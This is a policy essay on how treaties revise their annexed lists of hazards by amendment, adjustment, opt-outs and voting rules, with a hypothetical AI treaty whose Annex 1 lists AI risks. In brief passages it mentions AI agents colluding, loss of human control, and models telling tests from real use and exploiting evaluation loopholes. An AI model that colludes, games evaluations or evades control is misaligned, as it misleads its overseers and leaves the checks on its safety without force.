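# How Lists of AI Risks Could Be Revised Without Renegotiating the Rules

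## What does it mean to revise a list without renegotiating the rules?

Many treaties that control dangerous things have two parts. The main text sets out the duties, such as a ban on trade or an obligation to stop production, and an attached list names the chemicals, species, drugs or weapons those duties apply to. Member states can usually change the list by a quicker procedure than the text requires, so they can act on new evidence without renegotiating the duties. Lists of AI risks now exist too, including in the European Union's AI Act, and the older treaties offer decades of experience in keeping such lists up to date.

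Article 5 of a hypothetical treaty on advanced AI obliges every developer to assess and reduce each risk in Annex 1, which lists three: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Two years later, researchers show that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from different firms can collude, or set off failures in one another that no single agent would cause. Annex 1 has no entry for this risk, so a developer could ignore it and still comply with the treaty.

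The member states can respond by renegotiating the wording of Article 5 and taking the result home for approval, or they can leave Article 5 alone and add a fourth line to Annex 1. They can add a line because the drafters wrote a list-based rule, which sets duties in the main text and applies them to whatever is on an attached list. The annex is the part of a treaty or law that contains the list, and states can change it by a simpler procedure.

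### Why treaty makers split the list from the text

Reopening a text is slow mainly because, after the diplomats agree, each government has to formally accept the new wording, usually by ratifying it at home. The change takes effect only once enough governments have done so. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007), a study of environmental treaties, gives the example of a 1995 amendment that would ban exports of hazardous waste from the rich countries of the OECD to the rest of the world. The amendment had still not taken effect in August 2006. Reopening also invites bargaining over the rest of the text. In the invented treaty, a government that never liked Article 5 could demand a weaker word than "reduce" in exchange for accepting the new risk.

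The clearest record comes from shipping. According to IMO's *Conventions*, the International Maritime Organization's guide to its own treaties, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances to take effect. Amendments in that period usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states, so the number required rose as more states joined. If 30 ratifications bring a treaty into force and 90 states eventually join, amending it under a two-thirds rule takes 60 acceptances.

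In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that took in the stranded amendments, and they gave most of its technical annexes a different amendment rule. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object beforehand. IMO calls this tacit acceptance. It is a form of silence procedure, in which a change takes effect unless someone objects by a deadline. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months. Other things also changed in 1974, but they can't easily explain why amendments went from no successes in six to routine success within two years.

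Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, sets the default rules for amending treaties with several parties. Under its fourth paragraph, an amendment does not bind a state that is already a party to the treaty and does not join the amendment, so both versions remain in force (FCDO, 1980). A state that joins the treaty later normally becomes a party to the amended version, but the old version governs its dealings with states that did not join the amendment.

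An amendment that binds only the states that accept it can produce absurd results. The United Nations' 2003 handbook on drafting the closing clauses of treaties describes one that enlarged the Committee on the Rights of the Child from ten experts to eighteen. The committee would have had eighteen experts for some states and ten for others. The member states instead treated the change as binding on everyone.

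There is no such easy way out for duties like those in Article 5, and the split is larger than the number of holdouts suggests. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) treats a treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of states. A treaty with six members has 15 such pairs. If one member stays out of an amendment, the old version still governs five pairs. If two stay out, it governs nine, which is most of the treaty.

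However, Article 40 opens with "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", which allows treaties to set simplified procedures for changing their annexes. Gehring explains that under the most common design, member states adopt a change by a set majority, and it then binds every state that has not objected within a fixed period, often 90 days. Annexes are easier to change mainly because a state that does nothing is bound by the change, whereas it would stay outside an ordinary amendment.

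Moving the list to an annex achieves little if states must still ratify each change. The 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism has an annex, but a change to it needs 22 ratifications and then binds only the states that have ratified the change.

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties and found amendment rules in 335 of them, including 163 procedures that apply only to annexes. Treaties with their own amendment rules had an average of 1.42 amendments each, compared with 0.10 for treaties without them. Part of that gap is probably because negotiators are more likely to write an amendment procedure when they expect a treaty to need changing.

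### The five parts of a revisable list

Somebody first has to propose a change, so it matters who is allowed to. Many treaties let only member states propose changes. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, for example, any state that applies a regulation may propose an amendment to it. In the invented AI treaty, the same rule would keep the new multi-agent risk off the agenda until some government decided to put in the effort to propose it, however strong the research was. The drafters could also let a scientific body propose changes, but this would lead to more proposals that no government wants.

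The proposal must then meet the listing criteria, which are the written tests for adding a hazard to the list, moving it within the list or removing it. Gehring argues that criteria change how states behave because states write them before they know which cases will come up. A government that does not know whether a test will apply to its own industry has reason to make the test fair. He describes this uncertainty as a partial "veil of ignorance", a term he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls. The veil would be thinner for AI than for wildlife, because a few countries host most of the leading developers and their negotiators would know quite well whose firms the criteria would bind.

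The criteria also have to settle whether the list covers hazards or risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how large the harm is. If two AI agents collude on prices in a laboratory, that demonstrates a hazard. The risk depends on how many such agents firms have deployed in real markets and whether anyone would notice the collusion. A hazard test allows listing as soon as the laboratory result is solid, whereas a risk test requires data on real use, which usually arrive later and are often held by the companies. Although Annex 1 uses the word "risks", its entries are hazards, and Article 5 leaves each developer to work out the risk from its own model.

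An assessment panel judges the proposal against the criteria and advises those who decide. Such panels mostly weigh existing research rather than do their own, and governments find their accounts hard to dismiss because experts from many countries have gone over them. Gehring gives the example of the ozone layer. Once a joint assessment had found that substitutes for an ozone-depleting chemical existed, a government could no longer defend inaction by claiming there were none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is something similar for AI. It is a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. But it makes no policy recommendations, and no treaty ties a list to its findings.

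The decision normally belongs to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of a treaty's member states. Treaties deliberately separate it from the panel's work, so that experts establish what the evidence supports and governments, which have to live with the consequences, decide what to do about it. Governments can reject a proposal that the panel has endorsed. They may decide by majority or by consensus, which in treaty practice means that nobody present objects strongly enough to block the decision. Consensus differs from unanimity because a state with no opinion counts as agreeing.

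The last element is how the decision binds states. With an opt-out, a state may declare within a set time that a change does not bind it, and the change goes ahead for everyone else. The Rotterdam Convention, which governs trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, gives states one year to opt out of changes to most of its annexes. Annex III, its list of chemicals, has no opt-out. The Conference decides changes to it by consensus, and they bind every member from a date the Conference sets. Under a silence procedure, objections can stop a change for everyone. The number needed varies by treaty, and under the 1958 vehicle agreement one is enough. Bélanger and Morin sort all the combinations into four families, according to whether a single state can block a change and whether it can stay out of one. In European Union law, the European Commission can change limited parts of a law through a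 delegated act unless Parliament or the Council objects.

These five parts also apply to changes other than additions. Suppose that Annex 1 has a Part A for risks that developers must assess and reduce, and a Part B for risks that they need only monitor. Moving multi-agent risk from B to A is up-listing, a move to stricter control. Down-listing moves an entry to looser control or off the list. The states can also attach an exemption, which keeps a use of a listed item allowed, often for a limited time. For example, they might let university laboratories run colluding agents in closed simulations for three years, because the research that justified the entry depends on such experiments.

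### Why a list of AI risks ages

The natural starting point for an AI annex is a risk taxonomy, an organised list of kinds of risk that regulators and companies use to decide what to assess and control. Many already exist. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The original search found 43 of the documents, and experts recommended the other 31 between May 2024 and December 2025. Few of the taxonomies describe any process for revision.

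Lists of AI risks become outdated as the technology changes. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone writing a list when agents were limited to ten-minute tasks had little reason to mention what groups of agents might do over a whole day. Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test that once gave good evidence about a risk already on a list may therefore stop doing so.

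The database also shows gaps. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks, and AI welfare, meaning harm to AI systems themselves, in 3%. These shares measure how much attention a risk gets, not how dangerous it is. A rarely listed risk may be new, or most experts may have considered it and thought it minor. A panel would apply criteria to determine which.

The same term can also mean different things in different frameworks. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for effects on jobs and human autonomy. If an annex listed either term without defining it, developers would be unsure of their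 duties.

A revision can also remove an entry while the harm continues. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by the United Nations. That choice is reasonable for a report, but a legal annex that copied it would have removed duties on developers without any finding that those harms had shrunk.

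### Consent against speed

These are reasons to make the list easy to change, but governments have long had a serious objection to such lists. In comments on treaty-making the United Nations collected from governments in the early 1980s, Spain complained of a tendency to abuse simplified amendment and tacit agreement with shortened time limits, reasoning that "States must know what obligations they are assuming". A government that ratified the invented treaty agreed to act on three risks. If a majority can add a fourth, and silence counts as consent, its developers may come under a duty that its parliament never discussed.

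Gehring is sceptical of the usual reply that annexes hold only technical detail, although the Rotterdam Convention does restrict them to "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters". The classification of whales and elephants under the treaty on wildlife trade is formally an annex matter, yet it has caused some bitter disputes. A new line in Annex 1 would look just as technical, but it would oblige every developer to pay for a new kind of testing. By Gehring's account, states noticed the problem, and most later environmental treaties reserved the simplified procedure for uncontroversial details.

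Yet a list that can change only with everyone's active consent goes out of date, as happened with the six stalled shipping amendments. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. A revisable list eases this dilemma only if entries can be removed as well as added, because an early mistake then does less harm.

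Opt-outs reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals began with 12 substances, and its members had added 20 more by the time Bélanger and Morin counted. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven, so much of the updated list was not legally binding on those countries.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer went further. Its members can tighten the limits on substances already under control if two-thirds of them vote to do so, including majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member six months later, even those that voted against it. Gehring, writing in 2007, knew of no other treaty that had copied this rule, and observed that the members had so far taken every such decision by consensus anyway. He thinks that states accepted the rule because they already knew the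 substances in question and expected to phase them out. States that signed up to an annex of AI risks would be in nearly the opposite position, because they would most need a fast procedure for adding risks that nobody can yet name.

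## What legal procedures change a treaty's list, and what does the voting rule do?

A procedure for changing an annex must specify how many states must vote for a change, how many must accept it before it takes effect, and which states it then binds. Drafters can answer each question separately. Bélanger and Morin counted 124 possible combinations in their survey of environmental treaties and found 52 in use.

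Most of the differences between those 52 matter only when a state objects. If all 40 members of a treaty want a change, almost any procedure will allow it, although some take years longer than others. The voting rule determines what happens when 39 want it and one does not.

### Four families of procedure

The agreements in the survey date from 1857 to 2015. Each is legally binding, has at least three member states and has a main purpose of protecting some part of the natural environment. Bélanger and Morin read all of them for rules on amending the text or the annexes, and found 491 procedures. Some treaties have more than one, for example one for the main text and another for the annexes.

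They then merged the 52 combinations into four families. A few of their coding choices affect the results. They counted consensus as unanimity. If a treaty's members must seek consensus but can vote when that fails, they counted the treaty as majority rule, even if its members have never voted. Where a treaty leaves one of the three questions open, they used the default rules in the Vienna Convention.

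Under a hard veto, a change needs the agreement of every state and then binds them all. For example, an amendment to a 2013 agreement on oil spills in the Arctic takes effect 120 days after the last member confirms that it has finished its domestic procedures. A soft veto also lets any state stop a change at the meeting, but a state that lets the change through can still decline to be bound by it. The treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture requires consensus to adopt an amendment and acceptance by two thirds of the members to bring it into force. The amendment then binds only the states that accepted it.

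A soft majority lets a large enough group adopt a change and leaves everyone else free to stay out. The UN climate convention works this way, allowing a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. Under a hard majority, the remaining members can neither block a change nor opt out of it. Under the 2006 agreement on tropical timber, for example, once enough members have accepted an amendment, the rest have 90 days to ratify it or they cease to be members.

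| Family | What one opposed state can do | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty, to 2015 | Median number of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Stop the change for everyone | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Stop the change for everyone, or let it pass and stay out | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | Stay out, without stopping the others | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | Accept the change or leave the treaty | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

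More than half of the procedures therefore give every member a veto, which is surprising for rules meant to make treaties easier to change. Among the procedures that apply only to annexes, however, 53% are soft majorities, probably because states mind less if members follow different versions of a technical schedule than of the core duties. A silence procedure can work as a veto or a majority rule, depending on how many objections stop the change. For instance, a single objection interrupts the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

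### One opponent, four outcomes

Suppose the invented AI treaty has 40 members, and 39 of them want to add multi-agent risk to Annex 1. The fortieth, which hosts several leading developers, opposes the change.

If the treaty has a hard veto, the fortieth state can keep Annex 1 at three entries by voting no or never ratifying. No state then has a new duty, including the 39 that wanted one. Bélanger and Morin note that states wanting to go further must find another venue. The 39 could sign a separate agreement among themselves, but they would then have two treaties to run, and the fortieth state would belong to only one.

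With a soft veto, the fortieth state can still block the proposal by objecting at the meeting. But objecting alone would hurt it diplomatically, so it may prefer to join the consensus, get the credit and then not ratify. Bélanger and Morin borrow the phrase "empty promises" for this. Once two thirds of the members, or 27 states, have accepted the change, it takes effect among them, and developers in the fortieth state carry on as before.

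Suppose 39 of a treaty's 40 states want to add an entry to its list. Under a soft majority rule, they can outvote the fortieth state, which can stay out of the change. If the treaty requires states to opt in, the new entry binds only those that ratify it, and a few supporters will probably never do so. If it requires states to opt out, the entry binds every state that doesn't object in time, which will probably include all 39 supporters.

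By Bélanger and Morin's method of counting pairs of states, the old list would still govern only 39 of the treaty's 780 pairs, or 5%. That figure is far too reassuring for AI, because Article 5 puts duties on developers. The share of the risk left uncovered therefore depends on which models come from the fortieth state, and those might be the most capable in the world.

Only a hard majority can bring those developers under the new entry against their government's wishes, and even then the government can leave the treaty. Of the 30 hard-majority procedures in the survey, 14 expel a state that does not accept an amendment, and the other 16 bind it unless it withdraws. If the fortieth state leaves, its developers escape the duties on all four risks instead of one, and the other members know this before they vote. Bélanger and Morin suggest that powerful states may accept hard majorities because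 a threat to leave carries more weight when the treaty cannot do without the state making it.

The 16 procedures that can bind an unwilling state mostly cover minor matters or states with little at stake. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests can bind members to amendments they never agreed to, but the original parties, the states able to carry out the tests, kept a veto. A few of the 16 do allow a majority to impose something important, including one in the treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Africa, but nobody has ever amended those treaties.

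### Do majority rules lead to more amendments?

Treaties with a soft majority have had about three times as many amendments as treaties with a hard veto, but the survey does not support the conclusion that dropping the veto triples the rate of revision.

Part of the gap comes from treaty size. Soft-majority treaties have a median of 38 members, and hard-veto treaties have a median of eight. Large treaties differ from small ones in many ways that could affect how often states amend them. Large groups also have more reason to choose majority rule, because the difficulty of reaching unanimity rises steeply with the number of states. Negotiators probably also choose looser rules when they expect a list to need frequent changes. A treaty on hazardous chemicals would have many amendments under any voting rule, because laboratories keep finding hazardous chemicals.

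Another problem is that the averages are calculated per treaty, and one treaty can contain several of the procedures that the families describe. A treaty might have a strict rule for its text and a loose one for its annexes, and the total number of amendments does not show how many were made under each rule.

Looser procedures do not always go with more amendments. Soft-veto treaties have had fewer amendments than the stricter hard-veto ones, and hard-majority treaties have had about half as many as the stricter soft-majority ones. There are only 30 hard-majority procedures, so one or two frequently amended treaties could shift their average a lot. The data are consistent with the idea that the opt-out explains much of the amendment activity under majority voting, since a majority will press ahead more readily when outvoted states can quietly stay out.

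Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties with the United States or Russia among their members are more likely than others to have a hard veto and less likely to have a hard majority. They measured how lopsided each treaty is by taking the richest member's share of the members' combined GDP and subtracting the share it would have if all were equal. In a treaty with four members, one of which has 70% of the GDP, the score is 0.45. A quarter of the hard-veto procedures are in treaties that score above 0.51, while in each of the other three families the top quarter starts at 0.30 or lower. Bélanger and Morin argue that a dominant state already gets much of what it wants by bargaining and sees little reason to give up that advantage by accepting a voting rule.

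Treaties that include China tend to use soft majorities, but this may only reflect the kinds of treaties China joins, so it may not be good news for an AI treaty. China had joined only 90 of the agreements with amendment procedures, against an average of 174 for the other states compared, and those 90 were mostly large global treaties, which normally use soft majorities anyway. An AI treaty would probably be lopsided and would need the United States. If the pattern in the survey held, its drafters would face strong pressure for a veto, especially if they began with a small group of countries.

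### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 can tighten its limits by a majority vote that binds even those that voted against the change. They have used this procedure repeatedly, on matters that cost industries money.

Talbot recounts in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* that data released soon after governments signed the treaty confirmed that chlorine and bromine compounds were linked to ozone loss, which had been uncertain during the negotiations. The drafters had allowed for new evidence by requiring regular reviews and including a quick procedure, called an adjustment, for acting on the results.

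An adjustment begins with an assessment. Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the consolidated edition from the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat, requires members to review the controls starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Expert panels prepare the scientific, environmental, technical and economic information for these reviews, and they published their first reports in 1989.

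The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the current text of the control measures, sets out the remaining steps. Based on the assessments, members may change the figures for how much harm each substance does, as well as the size and timing of cuts in substances already controlled. The Secretariat must send out any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.

At the meeting the members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. A proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes, including separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. If 150 developing countries and 48 others vote, it needs at least 132 votes in total, with at least 76 from the developing countries and 25 from the others. A proposal with 174 votes in favour would fail if only 24 came from outside the developing group.

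Once the members have decided on a change, the United Nations notifies every government, and the change takes effect six months after that notice unless the decision sets another date. No parliament has to ratify it. Most of the adjustments that members adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). An adjustment can be very short. One item in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for the ceiling on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a group of refrigerants, which tightened the limit for every country the ceiling applied to.

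The original voting rule required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled substances, so a few heavy users voting together could defeat any proposal. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*, members replaced this test with the double majority at their second meeting, where they also agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of carrying out cuts. The new rule gave developing countries a collective veto over cuts that would bind them.

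The members have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Five of the seven came in the first decade, when there was most left to cut. The substantial 2007 round brought forward the end of HCFC use in developing countries.

The treaty's members have never needed the fallback vote. When they met in July 2026 to settle who would sit on a committee, the head of the Secretariat hoped to avoid a vote because it would be the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026). They avoided it, so every adjustment has passed by consensus, and Gehring's observation from 2007 still holds.

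The voting rule can still influence decisions made by consensus. Diplomats know roughly how a vote would go, and Bélanger and Morin cite the view that this expectation shapes the consensus. A lone objector under the Montreal rule would lose a vote, so it has good reason to bargain for a concession and then go along. But it is hard to tell how much this contributed to the treaty's success, because the ozone fund, the availability of substitutes and the small number of producers would all have made agreement easier under any rule.

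### Why a new substance takes longer

The adjustment procedure applies only to substances already on the Protocol's lists. To add a substance, members must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

Members adopted both adjustments and an amendment at several of the same meetings, so the two routes can be compared fairly directly. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* gives the dates. The adjustments of 1990, 1992 and 1997 each took effect the following year, and the amendments from those meetings took effect one year after the adjustments. The larger difference is in coverage. The adjustments bound every member on the day they took effect, but it took until 2014 for all 197 members of the time to ratify the four amendments of the 1990s.

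Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol was harder. Manufacturers introduced them to replace the chemicals the Protocol was phasing out. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. Members discussed them for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment. They adopted one at Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. By July 2026, nearly ten years after its adoption, 173 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

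At the same July meeting, Lesotho asked for a scientific and technical assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's controls. It withdrew the request but may raise the matter again. Members could not act on nitrous oxide through an adjustment, however strong the evidence became. The invented AI treaty would have the same problem if it copied the Montreal design. Members could quickly demand more rigorous tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but adding multi-agent risk would require ratification.

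The Protocol does put pressure on states to accept new controls. Under the London Amendment, members must ban trade in a controlled substance with any state that has not accepted the controls on it, unless a meeting of the members finds that the state is complying anyway. This rule probably helped bring in the last states, since a country that wanted to keep trading a listed chemical had to accept the limits on it. Putting similar pressure on a state that hosts AI developers would mean shutting their products out of other members' markets, and those members might be unwilling to do without those products.

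### Consensus under the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention has a much milder aim than the Montreal Protocol and bans no chemicals. Each country decides whether to allow imports of the chemicals listed in the Convention's Annex III, and exporting countries must ensure that their companies follow those decisions. The Convention has 167 members, and Annex III has grown from an initial 27 chemicals to 56, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), a daily reporting service's summary of that year's talks.

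Listing usually starts when governments ban or severely restrict a chemical at home and notify the Convention. The assessment panel, the Chemical Review Committee, checks these notifications against the listing criteria. If notifications from at least two regions of the world meet the criteria, the committee drafts a guidance document and recommends the chemical for listing. Pesticide formulations that are especially dangerous to use follow a separate route.

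The Conference of the Parties then decides by consensus, so one government can keep a chemical off the list. Because members also cannot opt out, the procedure is a hard veto in Bélanger and Morin's terms.

Chrysotile, the white asbestos that builders have used widely in cement products, has been stuck there longest. In 2006 the Conference accepted the panel's finding that it met the criteria, so the dispute can't really be about the evidence by now. At the 2025 meeting many countries again supported listing it, six opposed, and the Conference put it on the agenda for the next meeting. Paraquat, a weedkiller, has a similar history. In 2025 Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela opposed listing it and disputed that it met the criteria. Those five and Guyana also opposed a separate entry for certain paraquat products, although the Conference had earlier agreed that these products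 qualified.

The 2023 meeting listed one pesticide and failed to list six other chemicals. Frustrated members proposed a new annex for chemicals that the panel had recommended but the Conference had failed to list. Those chemicals would have been subject to the Convention's import procedure, but only among countries that ratified the new annex. This would have replaced the veto over the blocked chemicals with something close to majority rule. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters vote it needed.

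The Convention therefore allows a vote on changing its text but not on adding a chemical to its list, even though an annex is supposed to make a list easier to change than the text. The two procedures are not fully comparable, because the text amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it. Still, if a few more governments had voted yes, the members could have created a new annex despite opposition, which is not how they can add a single pesticide.

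The 2025 Rotterdam Convention meeting considered ten chemicals and listed two, the pesticides carbosulfan and a form of fenthion. The Conference had agreed in 2015 that fenthion met the criteria, ten years before listing it. It deferred the other eight chemicals to its next meeting. One was chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that governments had agreed to eliminate under the Stockholm Convention only days earlier, at the same set of meetings in Geneva. Russia opposed listing it under the Rotterdam Convention, arguing that it did not meet the criteria.

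### The objectors' reasons, and the case for consensus

Some objections concern the panel's work, such as Brazil's complaint that the panel recommends chemicals based on national regulatory decisions that "clearly lack in quality". Other objections concern overlap with other treaties. Opponents of listing methyl bromide, a fumigant, pointed out that the Montreal Protocol already controls it, and worried that a listing could disrupt the quarantine treatments the protocol allows. Opponents of listing mercury argued that the treaty dedicated to it already dealt with the mercury trade.

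The main complaint about listing is its effect on trade. Annex III requires countries only to share information and respect import decisions, but other organisations attach their own consequences to a listing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate international framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of markets where buyers want certified produce. A government that votes for a listing may therefore be agreeing to much more than the Convention requires.

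Supporters of listing doubt that it harms trade. Observers at the meeting said the big certification bodies had already marked the blocked chemicals as hazardous. One observer told Earth Negotiations Bulletin, "Some say listing has negative trade consequences, which they can't systematically prove." The same report notes that countries that used fenthion and carbosulfan blocked them in earlier years, while almost all the chemicals still outstanding are held up by countries that produce them. That pattern fits commercial interest better than scientific doubt, though countries may have both motives.

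Consensus still has a reasonable defence. Without an opt-out, the veto is the only protection a reluctant state has. Majority voting would let countries that do not make or use a chemical impose the commercial cost of listing it on those that do, through certification rules that the Conference does not control. A listing agreed by consensus also applies to every member. Carbosulfan and fenthion were listed for all 167 members, including those that had resisted for years, whereas opt-outs leave gaps like those Australia, India and China have left in the Stockholm list.

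This defence is strongest against a hard majority and fairly weak against an opt-out. The 2023 proposal would have let every government stay out of the new annex, so no state would have had a duty it had not accepted, and it still fell short. Some governments may have disliked the precedent or the extra bureaucracy. Others probably expected buyers and certifiers to react to a chemical's appearance on any Rotterdam list, whichever countries had ratified it. An opt-out releases a state from the treaty's duties but does not change how the market reacts to the listing.

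Chlorpyrifos is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because largely the same governments considered it under both treaties in the same fortnight. Stockholm, the stricter treaty, listed it, and Rotterdam, the milder one, didn't. The evidence on the chemical can't easily explain the difference. The voting rule might, but so might the long list of temporary exemptions that Stockholm's members obtained, or Stockholm's funding mechanism to help poorer countries comply, which Rotterdam lacks. All three make it easier for a reluctant government to give way. The comparison covers only one chemical and can't separate their effects.

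Attempts to repair the Rotterdam procedure have made little progress. In 2025 Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the Convention's effectiveness, but the European Union resisted creating another body. Kazakhstan proposed that any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings could come off the agenda. That would have let an objector get a chemical dropped by holding out for three meetings in a row, and Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after debate. The members settled on extra training for the panel and a request for information on how outside bodies use the list. They also again postponed a decision on the voting provisions in their general rules of procedure, which remain in square brackets, the mark diplomats use for text that has not been agreed.

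Montreal's members changed their voting rule three years after signing, in a package that included money for the countries whose cooperation they needed. Rotterdam's members tried to get around theirs after nearly two decades of blocked listings. By then, the states that benefited from the veto knew exactly which of their products it protected. Gehring's point about the veil of ignorance applies to voting rules as much as to listing criteria, and it is a reason to settle an AI annex's voting rule before anyone knows which risk will come up first.

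## How does a chemical get onto the Stockholm Convention's lists?

In May 2025 the members of the Stockholm Convention agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos, days before the Rotterdam Convention's members refused to list it. The Stockholm Convention controls persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which last a long time, travel far from their source, build up in living tissue and cause harm. Member states must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B, and minimise releases of those in Annex C, which form as unwanted by-products of processes such as burning waste.

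An assessment panel, the POPs Review Committee, judges each candidate. By October 2025 it had recommended adding 22 substances to the original 12, and the Conference of the Parties had listed all 22, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). Still, governments argue hard over what the committee should accept as proof and which uses of a listed chemical to exempt.

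### Screening a proposal

Only a member state can propose a chemical, so the committee that reviews chemicals can't start a review on its own. The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* outlines the process under Article 8 of the treaty. The government sends its proposal to the Secretariat, which checks that it contains the required information and passes it to the committee. Several recent proposals came from Europe. The United Kingdom proposed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, Switzerland proposed a group of dioxins, and Norway and the European Union each proposed a flame retardant. The EU also considered proposing siloxanes, a group of silicon-based chemicals, but didn't go ahead.

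The committee first tests the proposal against the listing criteria in Annex D. They cover four properties, and three of them come with numbers.

| Property | Numerical test | Evidence that can count instead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to cause concern |
| Bioaccumulation (build-up in living things) | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water; without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife or people |
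| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for chemicals that travel significantly by air | Measurements far from any source, or data and models showing transport by air, water or migratory species |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to health or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest it |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a substance to break down. If a chemical has a half-life of six months in soil, a quarter of it remains after a year. If its half-life in air is two days, about 3% remains after ten days, and in that time a steady wind of five metres per second would carry it more than 4,000 kilometres. Log Kow measures how readily a chemical dissolves in fatty material compared with water. A value of 5 means it dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol, an alcohol that chemists use as a stand-in for fat, than in water.

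Because of the last column, a chemical that misses a numerical threshold can still pass. Article 8 also requires the committee to apply the criteria "in a flexible and transparent way" and to weigh all the information together. Regulators call this a weight-of-evidence approach, in which several weak pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion can be enough, even if no single study would be.

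UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, shows how flexible the criteria can be. When the committee screened it in January 2021, members doubted whether a chemical could count as travelling long distances if it did so inside plastic debris and the seabirds that swallow it. They passed it anyway and commissioned guidance on long-range transport. The committee has since accepted plastic as a means of transport for UV-328 and for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant. A strict two-day test in air would have ruled this out, and the treaty's drafters had little reason to think about drifting plastic in 2001. The drawback of flexible criteria is that members can disagree about whether a chemical has met them.

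If the committee rejects a proposal at screening, the country can submit it again. After a second rejection, the country can ask the Conference to overrule the committee. It can make a similar appeal at the next stage.

### The risk profile and the evaluation of controls

A chemical that passes screening under Annex D moves on to a risk profile, for which governments and observers submit the information described in Annex E. The committee then decides whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm "such that global action is warranted". Because the committee has to judge whether harm is likely far from the source, this stage comes closer to a test of risk than screening, which is mostly a test of hazard, or what the chemical is able to do.

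If the answer is yes, the committee evaluates possible controls using the social and economic information in Annex F, including what the chemical is used for, what could replace it and what replacement would cost. It then recommends which annex should list the chemical and any exemptions. Considering costs last is sensible because it gives governments that fear the cost of a ban less excuse to dispute the toxicology. But members can anticipate the cost earlier, so their disputes about the evidence may still be partly about cost.

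Governments nominate the committee's 31 experts, and the Conference appoints them. In October 2025, eight came from Africa, eight from Asia and the Pacific, seven from the group that includes Western Europe, Canada and New Zealand, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Central and Eastern Europe. That month's meeting also had 109 observers from 56 governments, industry associations, campaign groups and other bodies, and many of them spoke.

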